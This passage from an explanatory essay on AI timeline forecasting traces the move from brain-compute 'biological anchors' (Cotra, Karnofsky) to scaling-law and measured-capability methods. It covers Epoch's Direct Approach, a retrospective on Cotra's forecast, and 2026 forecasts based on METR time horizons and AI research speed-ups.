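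Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, accepted many of these criticisms in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021). He thought it unlikely that anyone would build transformative AI by the brute-force training that Cotra's model assumes. He also thought compute was probably not the only obstacle, since developers would also need suitable data and practice tasks. But he thought the anchors could still show which dates would be surprising.

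Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, and had little sympathy for estimates above 50%. Cotra projected that by 2060 developers could afford nearly the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing. They would also have had 40 years to solve the other problems. Karnofsky put the chance by then at 50%, and found it hard to see how anyone could defend a figure below 25% or above 75%. He put the chance at two in three by 2100, when developers could afford as much computation as all animals in history have performed.

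This is a sensible use of a brain estimate. If a generous estimate of the compute required becomes affordable, lack of compute is no longer a good reason to expect a long delay. But a large estimate doesn't show that AI can't come early, because better software might make most of that compute unnecessary. Karnofsky's ceiling of 50% for 2036 is therefore the weakest of his limits, and several forecasters now give probabilities well above it.

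### Leaving out the brain

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published in 2023, bases its estimate of training compute on scaling laws rather than on any figure for the brain. Scaling laws describe how a language model's prediction error falls as developers use more compute to train it.

Even a perfect model would make some errors, because people's next words aren't fully predictable. Suppose a model's error exceeds that minimum by 0.01 units per token, in natural-logarithm units. A perfect judge comparing the model's text with human text would gain that much evidence from each token on average. After 1,000 tokens, the evidence would add up to 10 units, or odds of about 22,000 to 1, so the judge could easily tell which text came from the model. If the excess error were a tenth as large, the judge would need about 10,000 tokens to reach the same odds.

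If a judge can't distinguish a model's work from an expert's over the length of a scientific paper, the model could presumably write one. The forecaster therefore chooses a length and uses the scaling law to work out how much training compute a model would need to pass that test at that length. Under the scaling laws that researchers have fitted since 2022, making the excess error ten times smaller takes roughly a million times as much compute.

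The Direct Approach's result is closer to an upper limit than a best guess, because a model can write a good paper without imitating human text perfectly. Training by trial and error or reasoning for longer can also improve a model's work without improving its predictions of human text. The Direct Approach avoids uncertainty about neurons, but the forecaster has to decide how long a passage must be before imitating it counts as human-level work, which is similar to Cotra's problem of choosing a horizon.

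### How Cotra's forecast held up

Astral Codex Ten's retrospective concludes that Cotra was right about most things but wrong about the speed of progress. She had expected effective compute for training to grow about 3.6-fold a year. Later data from Epoch AI showed it growing 10.7-fold a year, combining a 3.6-fold increase in actual compute with a threefold increase in algorithmic efficiency.

Cotra's biggest error was in software. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. She relied mainly on a study which found that, after seven years of progress, training an image classifier to match AlexNet took 44 times less compute. That is an improvement of about 70% a year, but she lowered it because she thought progress would be slower on transformative AI than on a simple benchmark. She also warned that she had spent less time on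 this part than on any other.

The retrospective describes the gap that AI had to cross as about 12 orders of magnitude. With constant growth, the time needed is:

12 ÷ log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 22 years

12 ÷ log₁₀ 10.7 ≈ 12 years

Starting from 2020, these give 2042 and 2032. The full models are more complicated. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of Cotra's model, which allowed for AI speeding up AI research, gave a median of 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into it in 2025, the date moved to 2030.

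Astral Codex Ten also reports that removing all the anchors except the one based on a human brain with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the forecast. But Sarma and colleagues say that modest changes to the biological estimates can shift it by decades. The disagreement is largely about growth rates. With growth of 10.7-fold a year, a tenfold change in the requirement moves the date by about a year, so only an enormous change could move it by decades. Shifts of decades are quite possible if growth is slower, or once companies can no longer keep increasing their budgets.

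The retrospective treats the corrected date of 2030 as a success for the method because it matches what other forecasters now expect. This agreement supports the new growth rates but gives little evidence about whether the brain was a good anchor. The anchors will remain untested until somebody builds transformative AI and its training compute is known.

They are hard to test even then, as a rough calculation shows. Cotra's compute requirements assume 2020 algorithms. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year since, a training run of 2–8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 1.5–6 × 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, just below her short-horizon estimate of 10³¹. If they have improved tenfold a year, as Epoch AI's more recent estimate suggests, the same run is equivalent to 2–8 × 10³³ FLOP, and AI passed her short-horizon estimate some time ago.

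### Forecasts in 2026

The forecasters who once used estimates of the brain's computation now mostly use measurements of what AI systems can do. Cotra, for example, works at METR, a research group that measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. A model's "time horizon" is the length of the tasks it completes successfully half the time.

In January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured on software tasks was about five hours, and Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) then reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a new model had already reached about 12 hours. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours, but she concluded that her forecast was much too conservative. In October, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared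 18 months of progress with earlier forecasts and found that experts, the public and people with strong forecasting records had all expected slower progress. The heads of AI companies were the only group that had been too optimistic, and they were only slightly so.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has kept the part of Cotra's method that estimates how much effective compute AI needs to reach a milestone and when developers will have that much. But it bases the requirement on the performance of existing systems instead of the brain. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they first used METR's time horizons to estimate when AI could replace a company's software engineers, but found this unsatisfactory because nobody knows what horizon such an AI would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

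The forecasters now prefer to measure how much AI speeds up engineers. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI as without it, the gain is 0.5. If they later work twice as fast as without it, the gain has doubled to 1. The forecasters estimate how long each doubling takes and extend the trend until the gain reaches the level they expect from fully automated coding.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues sharply shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance by then.

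All of them now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They compared several methods, including trends in how much AI speeds up research and in how many of Anthropic's research tasks are automated. Most of the methods put the first milestone between early 2027 and mid-2028. None of the listed methods starts from an estimate of the brain's computing power.

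These methods have weaknesses of their own. Some of the data come from employees' estimates of how much AI helps them, which Lifland and colleagues say may be too high. The methods also overlap, since several depend on METR's estimate or on information from the same company.

Brain estimates are still in use where no measurements exist. *GATE*, for example, relies on Carlsmith's for tasks that AI can't yet do.
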